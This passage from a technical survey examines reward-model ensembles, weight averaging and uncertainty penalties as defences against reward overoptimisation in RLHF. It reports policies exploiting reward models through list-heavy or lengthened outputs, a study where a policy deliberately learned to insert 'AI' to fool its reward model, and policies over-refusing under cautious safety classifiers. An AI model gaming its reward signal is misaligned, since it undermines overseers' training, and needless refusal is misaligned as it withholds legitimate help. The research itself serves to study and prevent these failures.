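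In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over a single model by about 30% when the labels had no noise and by about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing disagreement, but it did decline under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

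Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, the cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score and by 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. This fits the account in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) that a policy maximising the mean quickly finds responses that some members, but not all, score too highly.

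Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would be too alike, so they pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times to compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

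The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences but disagreed about which responses were best. At the largest size, two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, and two with separate pretraining did so in 40%. Separate pretraining also gave better results. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary one:

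| Reward (largest size) | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Under reinforcement learning, policies exploited single reward models most often and separately pretrained ensembles least often, but they still exploited both. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, the separately pretrained ensemble's gold score fell from −0.37 at a KL penalty of 0.1 to −0.82 at 0.01, while a single model's fell to −1.78.

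Some faults appeared whether the policy was trained against a single member or the whole ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the dialogue responses in the human data, but roughly half of the policy's responses after training. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the policy was trained for factual accuracy, its news summaries became short and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of false statements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, to a region where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way. A harmlessness ensemble could fail similarly if every member had learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety.

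The two studies also disagree about taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores. Coste and colleagues found it highly effective, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the other rules, though slightly better than the mean with small reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues' small models and noisy labels may have produced more errors that only some ensemble members shared, which the minimum can filter out. Their gold model also supplied the labels, so they could not observe errors that came from the labels.

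Later work has mostly supported the more cautious view. Afrin and Shihab had five judges select from 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting by the five judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a method that weights judges by their error correlations each got one more problem right than the mean, which is too small a difference to show that they work better. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

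Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching theoretical result. As members are added, the ideal policy's gold score approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all reward models that the training procedure could produce. Training on that average is as good as training on the gold reward if the models' errors average to zero, but the policy learns any bias they share. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ members, times a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty of 0.001, the worst-case constant exceeds $e^{2000}$, so the guarantee is of no practical use at the settings used in the Jev and DeepSeek-R1 runs.

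### Averaged weights and other cheap substitutes

An ensemble of five models has to score every response five times, and each refit means training all five again. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed for scoring to that of one model. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, and then averaged their weights. In summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Increasing the number of averaged models from two to six to ten delayed the collapse of the control reward, their equivalent of a gold score, but didn't rule it out.

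Averaging the members' weights produces a working model only if the members share their pretraining. A developer therefore can't average the separately pretrained members that did best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging keeps the features that every run has learned and weakens what individual runs have memorised, such as mislabelled examples. This helps against noisy labels, but a shortcut that every run has learned would also survive.

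Other ensembles save computation by sharing most of a network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which members share a network but have separate output layers, and another in which each member adds its own small set of weights (LoRA). It cites a comparison in which the LoRA design protected better against reward hacking, perhaps because its members shared less.

Some methods estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to predict a distribution of possible rewards for each response. It measures uncertainty by how much these distributions overlap, and lowers the reward when uncertainty is high. It reports more stable training and the best final performance of the methods compared, if the penalty's weight is well chosen. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal representation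 lies far from those of the starting model's outputs. This could catch a response that every member of an ensemble confidently overrates, but it would also penalise safe answers that are unusual.

### What refitting changes

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward model. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees don't cover the case where the policy and judges train together. Whether ensembles help in these settings probably depends on which data each member is trained on.

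Refitting all members on the same policy outputs may make them more alike. Suppose each member's error has a shared part and a private part, both with variance 0.5, and refitting cuts the private variance to 0.1 without changing the shared variance. The correlation between members' errors then rises from 0.5 to 0.83. For five members, the error variance of the mean falls only from 0.60 to 0.52, while the average disagreement, which is the ensemble's warning signal, falls by 80%.

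Labels on the policy's own outputs can also give ensemble members a shared error. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a policy deliberately trained so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without the word 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on the rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%. Any ensemble member trained on these rankings would be trained on the same correlation between the word and quality. Hahm and colleagues tried existing remedies, including weight averaging and repeated refitting, and none solved the problem without making responses worse.

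Members from different rounds differ more, because each has learned to recognise a different version of the policy. With provenance labels, the ideal member from round $t$ returns $\log p/q_t$, where $q_t$ is the policy at that time. In the earlier example, the policy had switched from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. An ensemble of the old and the new discriminator would give these scores:

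| Type of response | New discriminator | Old discriminator | Mean | Minimum | Replay mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented answer | 1.61 | −2.28 | −0.34 | −2.28 | −1.61 |
| Unhelpful refusal | −2.28 | 1.61 | −0.34 | −2.28 | −1.61 |

Each discriminator alone gives its highest score to one of the faults, but the mean and the minimum of their scores both rank the correct answer first, as replay does. An old discriminator can't forget because its weights are frozen, but it may score new kinds of output arbitrarily. If many old members overrate a new fault, the mean will respond slowly to the latest refit. When Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, the results were no better than those from pooling the data, so replay is the simpler choice unless the old data are unavailable.

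GANs with several discriminators are a close parallel, because all the discriminators keep training on the generator's latest outputs. The generator can train against their average score or their minimum score, which comes from the discriminator it fools least. If all the discriminators see the same images and reach the optimum, they return the same density ratio, and the extra ones add nothing. Giving each discriminator a different view, such as small patches or the whole image, makes them detect different faults. A discriminator with a restricted view is also less likely to separate real from generated images perfectly, so its scores may stay informative for longer.

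### The price of a cautious minimum

Taking the minimum safety score across an ensemble, so that one classifier is enough to flag an answer, increases false alarms as well as detections. Suppose each of five classifiers catches 30% of disguised harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of unusual safe ones, and their errors are independent. The ensemble then catches 83% of the harmful answers but also flags 41% of the safe ones. If the errors are correlated, both figures fall towards those of a single classifier.

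If every member scores a plain refusal as safe, but an unusual helpful answer often triggers one of these false alarms, group-relative advantages favour the refusal. Several policies in the safety experiments already refused too much with one classifier, so anyone using the minimum score needs a gold score that includes usefulness. A disagreement penalty has the same weakness, though the developer can adjust the penalty's strength with $\lambda$.

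### Different signals instead of more copies

By the variance formula, averaging two equally accurate signals with independent errors halves the variance. Averaging copies with $\rho = 0.5$ cannot reduce it by more than half, however many copies are used. A developer with one text classifier may therefore gain more from adding a second kind of evidence than from adding four more classifiers trained on the same labels. The second kind of evidence could be, for example, a probe on a frozen copy of the model, an automatic check of what a program does, or human review of a sample.

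However, signals that use different inputs can still have correlated errors. A probe and a text classifier trained on the same judge's labels can both inherit its mistakes, as Wehner and Fritz's ten probes could. Classifiers from different companies can also share errors, as Jev and Llama-Guard-3 did. The second signal must be reasonably accurate too. If its error variance is four times that of the first, their plain average has 1.25 times the error variance of the first signal alone, so the developer should give the second signal less weight.

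*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers a response's reward when models disagree about it and also when annotators do. Models trained on the majority label may all be confident about a response that people find ambiguous, in which case only the annotators' disagreement would lower its reward. In that work, three noisy versions of the reward stood in for human annotators. Real annotators can also agree on a mistake, for instance when only a chemist would notice a dangerous error in a chemistry answer.
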